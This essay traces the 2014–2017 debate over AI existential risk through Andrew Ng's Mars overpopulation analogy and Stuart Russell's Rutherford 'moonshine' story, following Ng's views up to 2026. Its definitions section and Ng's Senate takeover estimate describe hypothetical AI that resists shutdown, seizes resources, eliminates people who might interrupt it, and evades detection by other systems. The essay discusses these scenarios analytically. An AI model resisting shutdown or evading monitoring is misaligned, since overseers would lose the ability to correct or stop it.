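# Overpopulation on Mars and Rutherford's Moonshine: Two Analogies in the AI Risk Debate, 2014–2017

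## The debate of 2014 and 2015 and the people in it

In 2014 and 2015 scientists, entrepreneurs and philosophers argued in public about whether artificial intelligence (AI) might endanger humanity, and whether anyone should be working on that danger yet. Two of their analogies stayed in use for years. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared work on preventing evil AI with work on overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a story about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic power "moonshine".

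Ng made the Mars analogy in Splinter's February 2015 interview, *The case against killer robots*. He saw nothing productive to do now about machines turning evil, just as he saw nothing productive to do now about overpopulation on Mars, though that would be a pressing problem if people some day settled the planet and crowded it.

Russell's moonshine story begins in September 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, as Russell tells it, the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more reactions. Russell concluded that an eminent scientist's claim that something is impossible may be overturned within hours.

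Russell told the moonshine story before Ng gave his interview, though readers who meet the two together easily mistake it for a retort to Ng. Russell told it in November 2014, in a comment on the website Edge.org aimed at the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had spoken of centuries. Ng gave his interview about three months later, and Siegel (2015) reposted it on the robotics site Robohub on 27 February. The interviewer contrasted Ng with the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, and the interview does not mention Russell.

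Russell later included both lines in *AI: The Story So Far*, a set of slides from 2016 that lists the reasons people give for ignoring the risk. He answers "It'll never happen" with Rutherford and Szilard, and gives the Mars line its own entry with a different answer. The confusion is understandable because Ng also talked in hundreds of years, and Russell's argument against Brooks applied to Ng nearly word for word. Ng kept using the comparison. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) quoted a version of it in March of that year, more than two years after the first.

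### Four terms

A *superintelligence* is a machine that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody in the debate thought that one existed or was close to completion. Writers on the subject usually distinguish it from human-level AI, which would only match people, but many expected superintelligence to follow quickly once human-level AI was built. Their reason goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that did it better than people could design an even better machine, which could then do the same.

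A *timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a given level. It may be a single date, though careful forecasters prefer to spread probabilities over a range of dates. In November 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*, which cites a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. Their median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Someone with that timeline can say without contradiction that human-level AI is probably decades away and that it might come within ten years.

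The *control problem* is the problem of keeping machines more capable than people under human control. The obvious solution, an off-switch, may not work. Russell argues in his slides that a machine is more likely to reach its goal, whatever the goal is, if it stays in operation and acquires more resources, so a capable enough machine has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between the objective a machine pursues and what people want. Russell's usual example is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got what he asked for, so even his food turned to gold. MIRI's example is a machine whose only aim is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The best way to do that is to turn all available resources into computers and get rid of anyone who might interrupt it.

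Neither example involves malice or consciousness. The two camps were sometimes arguing about different kinds of machines. Ng and his interviewer talked about software that turns "evil" and about whether machines would become sentient, while Russell and MIRI worried about a machine that is very good at pursuing the wrong objective.

### Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell

Ng had built much of the technology under debate. He taught machine learning at Stanford, co-founded the online-course company Coursera and helped create Google Brain, according to *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015). Google Brain was Google's project on deep learning, a method in which a program adjusts a large network of simple mathematical units until it produces the right output for many examples. Baidu hired Ng in 2014. The division he started there grew to 1,300 people,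 according to *AI Guru Andrew Ng on the Job Market of Tomorrow*, and worked on Baidu's search engine and virtual assistant, among other products.

A few weeks before the Mars remark, Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, interviewed Ng as he came off stage at a conference in San Francisco. Ng said that Baidu often trained networks with tens of billions of connections. He also said that deep learning was very good at one thing, mapping an input to an output, such as a photograph to a caption, and that getting machines to learn concepts was going to be hard. Asked later by email whether AI was a threat, he called the fears of "evil killer robots" overblown. He was more worried about jobs. He wrote that the United States had 3.5 million truck drivers and that self-driving vehicles might affect their work. He wanted government and business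 leaders to discuss that seriously, and he thought the talk of killer robots distracted them from it.

Russell wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post of May 2015, 1,200 universities used it. Russell's concern about advanced AI predates the headlines, as the textbook's 2009 edition already discusses the possibility of runaway self-improvement by machines and the difficulty of building friendly ones. By 2015 he also sat on the advisory boards of two organisations that study the dangers of AI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. He was therefore a campaigner of sorts as well as a researcher, much as Ng was both an executive and a researcher. Russell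 went on to direct Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to the Bennett School's profile *Stuart Russell*.

### The book and the warnings

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. He argued that a superintelligence might arrive surprisingly soon after human-level AI, whenever that came, and that people would need to solve the control problem before the first superintelligence existed. The book opens with a fable in which a flock of sparrows decides to raise an owl as a servant, and all but one want to find an egg first and work out how to tame the owl later. The book sold remarkably well for a work of philosophy, and Musk endorsed its argument in August, remarking that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

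Russell had already gone public in May, when he, Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for the *Independent*. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. If an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would just tell it to call on arrival and promise to leave the lights on, yet this was more or less how people were treating AI.

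The celebrity warnings got far more attention. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported Musk telling a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. On 2 December Hawking told an interviewer that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about the software he used to communicate. The BBC also spoke to Rollo Carpenter, who made the conversation program Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within the next few decades, sooner than Ng did, but was still betting that it would be a force for good.

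### "The Myth of AI"

Russell told his story in a discussion on Edge.org, between Musk's warning and Hawking's. The site publishes essays by scientists and invites other scientists to comment. On 14 November 2014 it published *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), the text of an hour-long talk by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had long criticised his own industry. News reports about Musk and Hawking had prompted the talk. John Brockman, the site's editor, mentioned Bostrom's book in his introduction and asked for comments of up to 500 words, and eighteen people responded.

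Lanier objected to what he called the mythology around the algorithms, the idea that programmers are creating a new form of life that will overtake humanity, though he had no quarrel with the algorithms themselves. He thought the mythology was already doing harm. In his view, it leads to promises that researchers cannot keep, and then to the funding collapses they call AI winters. It makes people too ready to trust recommendation programs about their own tastes. It also hides human work. Automatic translation depends on fresh examples from millions of human translators, and the companies that collect those examples do not pay for them, which is easier to get away with when the public believes a machine is doing the translating.

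Lanier proposed a thought experiment about the danger itself, in which someone works out how to print cheap drones that can kill, and either disaffected teenagers or terrorists send them out, or an AI does. He held that the difference hardly matters, because the harm comes from the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, and society would have to find a way to control the drones in either case. MIRI replied that this is like saying humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not at all because of their intelligence. This is a strong reply to Lanier's argument as a general rule, since a cleverer opponent can find actuators that nobody thought to guard, but it is weaker against his practical point that the drones would need controlling anyway.

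Lanier also disputed enthusiasts' claim that understanding must come soon because progress in computing and neuroscience is accelerating. Nobody knows how far there is to go, he argued, so acceleration alone can't establish when we will get there. He used this argument against people who promise intelligent machines soon, but it counts equally against anyone who is certain that they are centuries off.

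Several comments addressed positions Bostrom had not taken. The physicist Lee Smolin wrote that the worriers seemed to offer only an extrapolation of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why an intelligent robot would want to depose its masters, and suspected that people predicting disaster were projecting alpha-male psychology onto machines. MIRI, itself a party to the dispute, answered that it did not rely on Moore's law, that it and Bostrom put more weight on later dates than the surveyed AI scientists did, and that its worry was about resources, not a lust for power. Russell's comment arrived after most of the others, so late that MIRI could mention it only in an update at the end of its reply.

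### The open letter and the press

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities two months later, and *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on 11 January. More than seventy AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and thousands more signed later. Russell is listed first among the prominent signatories, followed by Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

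The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mildly worded. It calls for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter itself doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, and a person could sign it while thinking that human-level AI was a long way off, as LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, did. The signatures show broad support for this kind of research in early 2015, but they are poor evidence of how many signatories shared Bostrom's fears.

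Newspapers and magazines simplified the debate into one between famous outsiders and the people who build AI. Ng's interview opens by contrasting him with Musk and Hawking, who are described as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". The Slate Star Codex blogger objected that such articles kept quoting the same few sceptics, and responded with a list of established AI researchers who took the risk seriously, starting with Russell. The blogger chose the researchers because they held that view, so the list doesn't show how common it was, but it does disprove the claim that no expert held it. The post also points out that the leading worriers agreed with the sceptics' two favourite points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. Russell had written on Edge.org that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research.

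### Three questions

Ng and Russell agreed on so much that their disagreement was narrower than the headlines suggested. In March 2015, readers of the web forum LessWrong tried to identify that disagreement while discussing the Mars analogy. One of them complained in the thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI"), that several separate issues were being conflated, including how soon advanced AI would come and whether anyone was defending the Hollywood picture of it. The two analogies differ on three questions.

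Ng talked of advanced AI as hundreds of years away, perhaps thousands. Russell gave no date in the moonshine story, which he used to argue that confident statements about what science cannot do have often been wrong.

When work on the danger should begin depends on both when the danger will arrive and the lead time, the years of work needed to have a solution ready. MIRI thought the control problem would take several decades of careful preparation, so it wanted to start at once, even though it expected human-level AI later than most of the surveyed scientists did. Ng said he did not know how to work on the problem productively so far in advance.

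Ng and Russell disagreed about whether ordinary AI research leads to the danger at all. Ng saw no realistic path from the software that he and his colleagues were writing to software that turns evil. Russell thought that mainstream research was already leading to the danger, because AI researchers had always tried to make machines better at achieving whatever objective they were given, and a wrong objective matters more as machines get better at achieving it.

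## Ng's case: too distant to work on productively

Ng made the Mars remark after sidestepping a question about sentient AI. The interviewer had asked whether he foresaw it within forty years, given steadily faster computers. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas, gave machine translation as an example, and named no date. Splinter's writer pointed out that he had not answered. Ng did use the Mars comparison to explain why he personally left the problem alone.

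People who repeat the line usually leave out the rest of Ng's argument. He said overpopulation on Mars "might be a serious problem" in hundreds of years, when he hoped people would have colonised the planet, and that they would have to deal with it. He expected someone to ask how he could not care about settlers dying of pollution, and he answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He同 applied the same reasoning to AI, saying that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or maybe thousands of years, but that this was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively. Ng therefore conceded in February 2015 that the danger might be real, that it might kill people, and that somebody might one day have to deal with it.

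### From "work" to "worry"

Ng's wording changed as he repeated the comparison. In March 2015 he gave a keynote at the GPU Technology Conference, run by the chip company Nvidia. insideHPC (2015) billed it as a talk that would separate hype from reality, now that people were linking deep learning to everything from world peace to "evil killer robots". Another wording from 2015 probably comes from this talk, though the blog post that quotes it, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), gives only the year. In it, Ng allows that there could be "a race of killer robots in the far future", but says he doesn't *work* on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he doesn't *worry* about overpopulation on Mars. In February he had talked about work in both halves of the sentence.

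By May, both halves of Ng's analogy were about worry, and only the word "productively" remained from his original point about productive work. Garling (2015), in *Why 'Deep Learning' Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines*, asked Ng for the most valid reason to fear destructive AI. Ng answered that a computer might turn evil centuries from now if someone had invented a technology that is unknown today. He said he did not worry about that, just as he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars, and asked how anyone could "productively worry" about a planet nobody had set foot on.

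In early 2016, Ng answered the question *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* on the website Quora. He wrote that worrying about evil superintelligence today was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He also complained that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom". This was more dismissive than his position a year earlier, when he had called overpopulation on Mars a potentially serious problem.

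On 9 March 2016, the day after a Google program had beaten a champion at the board game Go, Ng spoke at Structure Data, a technology conference in San Francisco. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes the most memorable version of his analogy: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng still admitted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to worry about. He did not object to other people starting committees on the subject, but he did not want to sit on one. This is close to what he had said in February 2015, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about misallocated resources, unless he thought committees used too few resources to matter. A year later, at Stanford's business school, he said that worrying about killer robots was only "a little bit like" worrying about Mars.

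Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne (2017) also apply the line to a subject it does not fit. In *AI's Promise and Risks*, they discuss an open letter in which 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, and they quote Ng as a voice of calm. But Ng had been talking about machines that turn on people without being told to, whereas an autonomous weapon kills because somebody built it and sent it out to kill. Their quotation also ends with a new assurance, that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". Knowing that would require knowing both when the danger will arrive and how long a solution would take. In February 2015, Ng had said only that he did not know how to begin.

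The change of verb from "work on" to "worry about" matters. "I don't know how to work on this" describes the state of a researcher's field, and a colleague could refute it by showing him a problem he could work on. "Worrying about this is like worrying about Mars" is a judgment of other people's concern. It also covers activities such as forecasting or watching for signs of progress, which people can do without having a solution. Readers of the March 2015 LessWrong thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* were already arguing about which of the two Ng meant. The thread's first title described Ng as "dissing" the concerns. One reader protested that he had only said he didn't know how to work on them productively, which seemed accurate even to someone who had looked into the matter. The person who had posted the interview answered that Ng had implied the concerns were ridiculous by picking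 a problem it would be absurd to work on. Both were right, because Ng illustrated a modest explanation with an immodest image.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the interviews of 2015 and 2016 contain an argument with four premises.

1. Dangerous AI is hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away.
2. No visible path leads from present software to dangerous AI.
3. Until such a system exists, or at least its design is in sight, researchers have nothing definite to study.
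4. The same effort has better uses, above all dealing with the jobs that AI will displace.

Ng concluded that working on evil AI now would be unproductive.

Ng never said how he had arrived at the figure of hundreds of years. When he gave it to Splinter, he said "I don't know" partway through. In an undated interview for Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he also said, without mentioning Mars, that general intelligence might take hundreds or thousands of years and that nobody could "even see a clear shot" at it. He seems to have used the number to mean that no route was in view. If so, his claim that general intelligence was far off depends on his claim that nobody could see how to reach it.

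In September 2015, Ng gave Harris a technical reason for the missing path. He said that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, the mapping of inputs to outputs that he had described earlier that year. Ng called this "such a narrow form of learning" and gave it as one reason why talk of superintelligence was overblown, since people learn in many other ways. People are very good at looking at the world and discovering things about it, which researchers call unsupervised learning, but the algorithms for that were rudimentary. On Quora he added that supervised learning is also limited by the supply of data that people have labelled.

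This is a good reason to think that the spam filters and photo taggers of 2015 would not become dangerous by themselves, but it is little help in estimating how soon somebody would find the missing ideas. Ng himself wrote in the Quora answer that everyone in his field hoped for a breakthrough and that none of them could predict when one would come. He told Garling in May 2015 that he didn't know what was going to happen in five years. The premise about distance is the weakest of the four, because someone that uncertain about breakthroughs can reasonably doubt that dangerous AI is close but has no grounds for confidence that it is centuries away.

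### Jobs

Ng's concern about employment was sincere. He raised it in nearly every interview and proposed remedies. He told Splinter that machines would displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. At Structure Data he said he expected deep learning to replace jobs "in the next couple of years", followed by a painful period while people retrained. He suggested that the government pay people a basic income set at a living wage, but he doubted that the United States was ready for one and thought that paying people to study might work better.

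He had explained that preference to Garling. Schools had taught each generation new routine tasks, so when tractors took over farm work, the next generation learned to work in factories. Automation would now require people to do creative, non-routine work, which nobody had yet managed to teach on a large scale. Ng had an interest here as chairman of Coursera, and he said in the Quora answer that he hoped its courses would be part of the solution.

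By 2017 he was making a harsher claim, that the hype about evil AI served to "whitewash" job displacement. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that he thought Silicon Valley needed to own up to the jobs its software would eliminate. On this view, the fear of superintelligence wastes time and also lets the industry discuss a glamorous future danger instead of an embarrassing present one.

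The argument from jobs works only if job losses and superintelligence compete for something. They hardly compete for researchers, since a computer scientist who gave up studying the control problem would not design a retraining scheme instead. They may well compete for the attention of journalists and politicians, which was the concern behind Ng's complaint on Quora about policymakers. So the argument bears on how much the public and the government should hear about superintelligence, but it is a much weaker objection to a few dozen specialists studying it.

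### Research without an object

Ng's argument is stronger without the dates. Even if dangerous AI is possible, would be a catastrophe, and is only forty years away, it may be that nobody can do useful work on it yet, because any useful answer depends on facts about the machine that nobody has. Engineers can't test a vehicle's brakes when they don't know whether it will roll, float or fly. On this reading, Ng could grant everything the worriers said about the stakes and still claim that researchers don't yet have anything to study. One LessWrong reader described this as Ng's "short objection", that he didn't see "a fruitful open problem", and remarked that the usual points of dispute did not address it.

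This version of the claim is hard to dismiss by pointing to the size of the danger. It is also easy to test, because a single piece of work that would help whatever form the machine took would refute it. Russell and the other organisers of the January 2015 open letter believed that they could already list such work. Ng also always limited the claim to the present, saying that the work was not productive *right now*. The reason for waiting is gone once researchers have systems that resemble the dangerous ones closely enough to learn from.

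The Mars image supports this part of the argument well because it shows that a problem can be serious, and even likely, before anyone can do anything useful about it. A plan made today to prevent crowding on Mars would be guesswork, since nobody knows how settlers would grow food, what they would build with or how many of them there would be. People would have to land, stay and multiply before the problem was clear enough to work on.

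The Mars image doesn't support Ng's other premises. It illustrates distance but isn't evidence that AI is distant. It fits the premise about the missing path badly, because everyone can name the stages on the way to a crowded Mars and would notice if people passed one. Populations also grow over generations, which would give the settlers a long warning, whereas Ng thought progress in AI waited on a breakthrough that nobody could foresee. The blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* makes a related complaint, that moving people and equipment to Mars is at best linear while AI had been improving exponentially. Its other main complaint, that a disaster on Earth matters more than one on Mars, doesn't answer Ng, who had granted that people would be dying.

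### Aliens in place of Mars, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio, whom Ng greatly respected, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ng responded in June with a letter to his newsletter's readers, *Existential Risk?* He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. The alarm reminded him of the one Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates had raised about ten years earlier, but he noted that this one was more intense and had "buy-in from prominent scientists". He felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and promised to talk to people who were worried and report what he learned.

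In October he reported on these conversations in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch, the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, an education company he co-founded. The people he had sought out told him that terrorists might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that AI might inadvertently drive humans to extinction, as humans have done to other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought that they boiled down to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not prove it wouldn't, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead space aliens to find us and wipe us out.

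Ng's Mars comparison was about working on a problem too soon, since people may well settle Mars and overcrowding there would then be a real problem. He later compared the risk to aliens, which nobody has any particular reason to expect, and so moved from questioning the timing to asking why anyone should believe in the risk at all without evidence.

He had also become more interested in the motives of the people who were worried. That same month he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported Hinton's reply that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the threat. Hinton's departure is evidence that corporate interest does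 not explain all of the fear, and Ng had written in the October letter that many of the worried people were sincere.

The fullest statement of his later position is the one he submitted to a forum of the US Senate that December. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* he tried to put a number on the danger by splitting a takeover into three steps. A leading system would have to adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, for instance because someone had asked it to reduce carbon emissions. He gave that less than 1 chance in 1,000 over the next hundred years. Other leading systems would have to fail to notice and stop it (less than 1 in 100), and it would then have to gain the means to kill everyone (less than 1 in 100). Multiplied together, the three come to

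1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000,

or one extinction from this cause in about a billion years.

Ng presented the calculation as an illustration and called some of his assumptions debatable. Its main weakness is that the steps are probably connected. Multiplying the figures is valid only if each later one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened, and a machine capable of planning the end of humanity would presumably also be good at avoiding detection and obtaining weapons. Raising the last two figures from 1 in 100 to 1 in 3 would bring the result to about 1 in 9,000.

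The statement also bears on Ng's old argument about productive work. The example of carbon emissions is a case of misalignment that involves no evil or sentience. To defend his low figure for the first step, Ng pointed to the behaviour of existing systems, which in his view already knew that people want them to obey laws and avoid harm. He also asked Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to write out catastrophic scenarios, including takeover, and estimate the probability of each. In 2015 he had not known how anyone could work on the subject productively, but by 2023 he was proposing a research programme. It was designed more to measure the danger than to prevent it, and he expected it to show that most of the worries were unrealistic.

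His position has changed little since. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter that he probably wrote in 2024, examines why people who know AI well describe takeovers "based less on science than science fiction". He thought one reason was that some entrepreneurs used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors. He was, however, more reassuring about employment than he had been in 2016. In November 2025 The Batch (2025) printed his answer to an 18-year-old who feared AI would leave him no meaningful work by the time he graduated. Ng told him there would be plenty for decades.

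In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, in a post that reached 150 million views. Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, disputes the claim about the industry, because The Next Web's own reporting on the posts that followed the resignation had found people imitating one another and no coordinated campaign. Constantin's account of the interview does not mention Mars, and neither do the Senate statement or the two letters of 2023. Ng seems to have stopped using the comparison some time after 2017, without retracting it.

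## Russell's case: experts' confident denials can be wrong

Russell first told the moonshine story to counter a claim, shared by Ng and Rodney Brooks, that dangerous AI was centuries away. Brooks had spent his career building robots, first at iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and then at Rethink Robotics, which he ran. On 11 November 2014, three days before the Edge conversation opened, he explained his view at length in a blog post carried by Robohub, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He also took part in the Edge conversation.

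Brooks believed that people who worried about malevolent AI were mistaking progress in one part of intelligence for progress in all of it. Deep learning could teach a program to tell whether an image showed a cat, but the program did not know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It also had no goals of its own. Brooks thought the Roomba had perhaps the most volition of any robot in the world, and a Roomba cannot tell a person from any other obstacle. A malevolent machine would need to understand the world directly, handle objects better than people do, and know people well enough to outwit them. Brooks noted that people had been flying winged machines for over a hundred years before anyone got one to land on a branch like a bird. He thought each of the abilities a malevolent machine needed would be much harder, and expected them to take thousands of scientists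 and engineers "most likely, centuries".

Brooks was less certain than this sounds. In the same post he called the time scale "a completely open question" and cited a report on 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The report found no difference between the experts' predictions and everyone else's, and a strong tendency to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing, which would make "centuries" a guess too. He never said that such machines were impossible.

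### *Of Myths and Moonshine*

Russell's comment, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, opened with Szilard's demonstration of fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus, in uranium on 3 March 1939. Szilard later wrote that he went home that night with very little doubt that the world was "headed for grief". Citing the historian Richard Rhodes, Russell then wrote that Szilard had the idea of the chain reaction on 12 September 1933, while crossing a road beside Russell Square in London. The day before, Rutherford had called hopes of power from atoms "the merest moonshine". Russell contrasted this gap of hours with the centuries Brooks had suggested.

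Rutherford, one of the people best placed to judge, declared atomic energy out of reach, and the key idea for harnessing it came about a day later. Anyone who had taken his word as a reason not to think about atomic weapons would then have lost that reason. Russell therefore argues that an authority's denial is not enough to justify ignoring a possibility that would be grave if real.

Rutherford's example is enough to show that experts' confident denials can be wrong, but it can't show how often they are. People remember his remark because it turned out to be wrong, and they rarely talk about the physicists who correctly dismissed perpetual-motion machines.

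Russell wrote that none of this proved that AI, "gray goo" or "strangelets" would be the end of the world. Gray goo is a swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, and strangelets are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of their own kind. He held that nobody needed a proof, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility".

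The probability in that standard is very low because the loss would be so large. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts, on average, to 8 million deaths. The requirement for a convincing argument is stricter. Russell said many arguments had been unconvincing, especially blunt extrapolations from Moore's law and stories in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil. This requirement separates his position from "it could happen", which is what Ng later thought the case for extinction amounted to. The moonshine story does not meet the requirement. Russell used it to remove an excuse for not listening, then gave the argument he expected to convince people, which concerns capable machines with misspecified objectives.

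Russell ended more hopefully than he began. Researchers in nuclear fusion treat containment as part of their subject, and he thought AI researchers could treat human values the same way. If they did, he wrote, the world "need not be headed for grief".

### From hours to years

Many readers probably met the story in a later, shorter version, which Russell wrote in answer to Edge's annual question for 2015. Slate Star Codex quoted the passage that May in its list of researchers who took the risk seriously. Russell no longer mentioned Brooks and instead answered unnamed people who saw "no conceivable risk to humanity for centuries to come", a more extreme view than the one in Brooks's blog post, which left the time scale open. He reminded them that the interval between Rutherford's assertion and Szilard's invention was "less than twenty-four hours".

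In the same answer, Russell gave a "much more immediate reason" for research on getting machines to share human values. Household robots and self-driving cars, he said, would need many of those values too. A reader who rejected the comparison with Rutherford could still support the research for that reason.

Russell set a higher threshold for action in an undated set of slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. He lists the belief that superintelligence is "right around the corner" as a misconception, and says that few AI researchers hold it. He adds that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict, and that people should address the issue now if there is a "non-negligible possibility in the medium term". In 2014 he had required only a possibility above the infinitesimal, and had named no period. Someone certain that Ng was right about hundreds of years could accept the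 test in the slides and still do nothing. Russell needed the moonshine story to shake that certainty, and he used it on a later slide to answer "It'll never happen".

By February 2017 Russell had shortened the interval again. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), a talk that Edge published, he said that the official position in physics "went from never to sixteen hours". He also used the story for a new purpose, as a parallel to the denial he saw among his colleagues. He had gone through their reasons for ignoring the control problem and thought they failed so plainly that they must come from a defensive reaction, though he also asked himself whether he was the one making a mistake. In the case of nuclear physics, H. G. Wells had written about atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, and the physicist Frederick Soddy had understood the risk and urged people to think about it in advance,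 but Rutherford simply denied that it could happen.

Including Soddy changes the lesson somewhat. If physicists disagreed, a careful listener in 1933 could have doubted Rutherford by noticing that not all experts shared his confidence, without distrusting experts in general.

Russell then limited the analogy by saying that he did not expect AI to go from impossible to invented overnight, "because we need more than one breakthrough". He thought that the one key step for nuclear energy was arguably Szilard's insight that neutrons could carry a chain reaction. An atomic nucleus repels protons because both are positively charged, but a neutron has no charge and can enter the nucleus.

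This was a considerable concession. Brooks had argued in 2014 that a dangerous machine would require several separate and very hard innovations, and Russell now agreed that there were several. They still disagreed about how long these would take, and a simple calculation shows how much room that leaves. Suppose that three ideas are missing and that researchers have a 10% chance of finding each of them in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that they find all three in the first year is

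0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 if only one idea were missing. Over ten years, however, the chance of finding any one of them rises to about 65%, and the chance of finding all three to about 28%. The figures are invented, but they show that needing several breakthroughs can all but rule out a surprise within a year without pushing the danger centuries away. And once researchers have found all the ideas but one, they are back in the position of the physicists of 1933.

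The concession did not reassure Russell. By his count, physicists demonstrated a chain reaction five or six years after Szilard's idea, which he called "an incredibly short time". If superintelligent AI were five or six years away, he said, people would not solve the control problem in time. With luck, they would contain the damage and learn from it, as engineers learned why containment matters from the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

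By then, Russell's case depended more on how long the work on control would take than on how fast Szilard was. The events of 1933 are not evidence of how long that work would take. Someone who thought researchers could solve the control problem in three years could accept everything Russell said about Rutherford and still plan to start when the danger was five years away.

### What the analogy assumes

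Russell's use of the story depends on progress coming in jumps, so that the recent pace doesn't show how far there is still to go. Ng did not dispute this, and was himself waiting for an unpredictable breakthrough. Brooks did, in effect, since he expected a long series of hard problems that would each take years of mathematics and engineering. Russell later had an example from AI itself, when Google's Go program beat leading players in 2016 and 2017. He noted that some experts had not expected this until 2097, if ever.

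The analogy also assumes that warning may be short. Other physicists had even less warning than the interval of hours implies, because at first only Szilard had the idea that overturned Rutherford's denial. He filed a patent for a reactor in 1934 and kept it secret. Physicists who relied on Rutherford's opinion would not have known that anything had changed until they heard of the idea or had it themselves. However, a field that needs several breakthroughs ought to give more signs along the way, provided that people publish them and others recognise what they mean.

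Ng would have contested the assumption that people can prepare for a danger before they know its mechanism. Wells's prediction only partly supports Russell on this point. Wells foresaw that atomic bombs would destroy cities, but he imagined that each bomb would go on exploding for weeks. An engineer who designed shelters or fire services for that kind of bomb would have wasted much of the effort. But very little of a diplomat's early work on an agreement to control such weapons would have been wasted, because an agreement depends much more on what a weapon does to a city than on its physics.

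The reasons Russell lists in his slides for starting early are mostly diplomatic, and they don't depend on having a design for a superintelligence. He argues that commercial and military momentum will only increase, that researchers need time to develop shared standards and concepts, and that a global system of regulation, if one turns out to be necessary, would take even longer.

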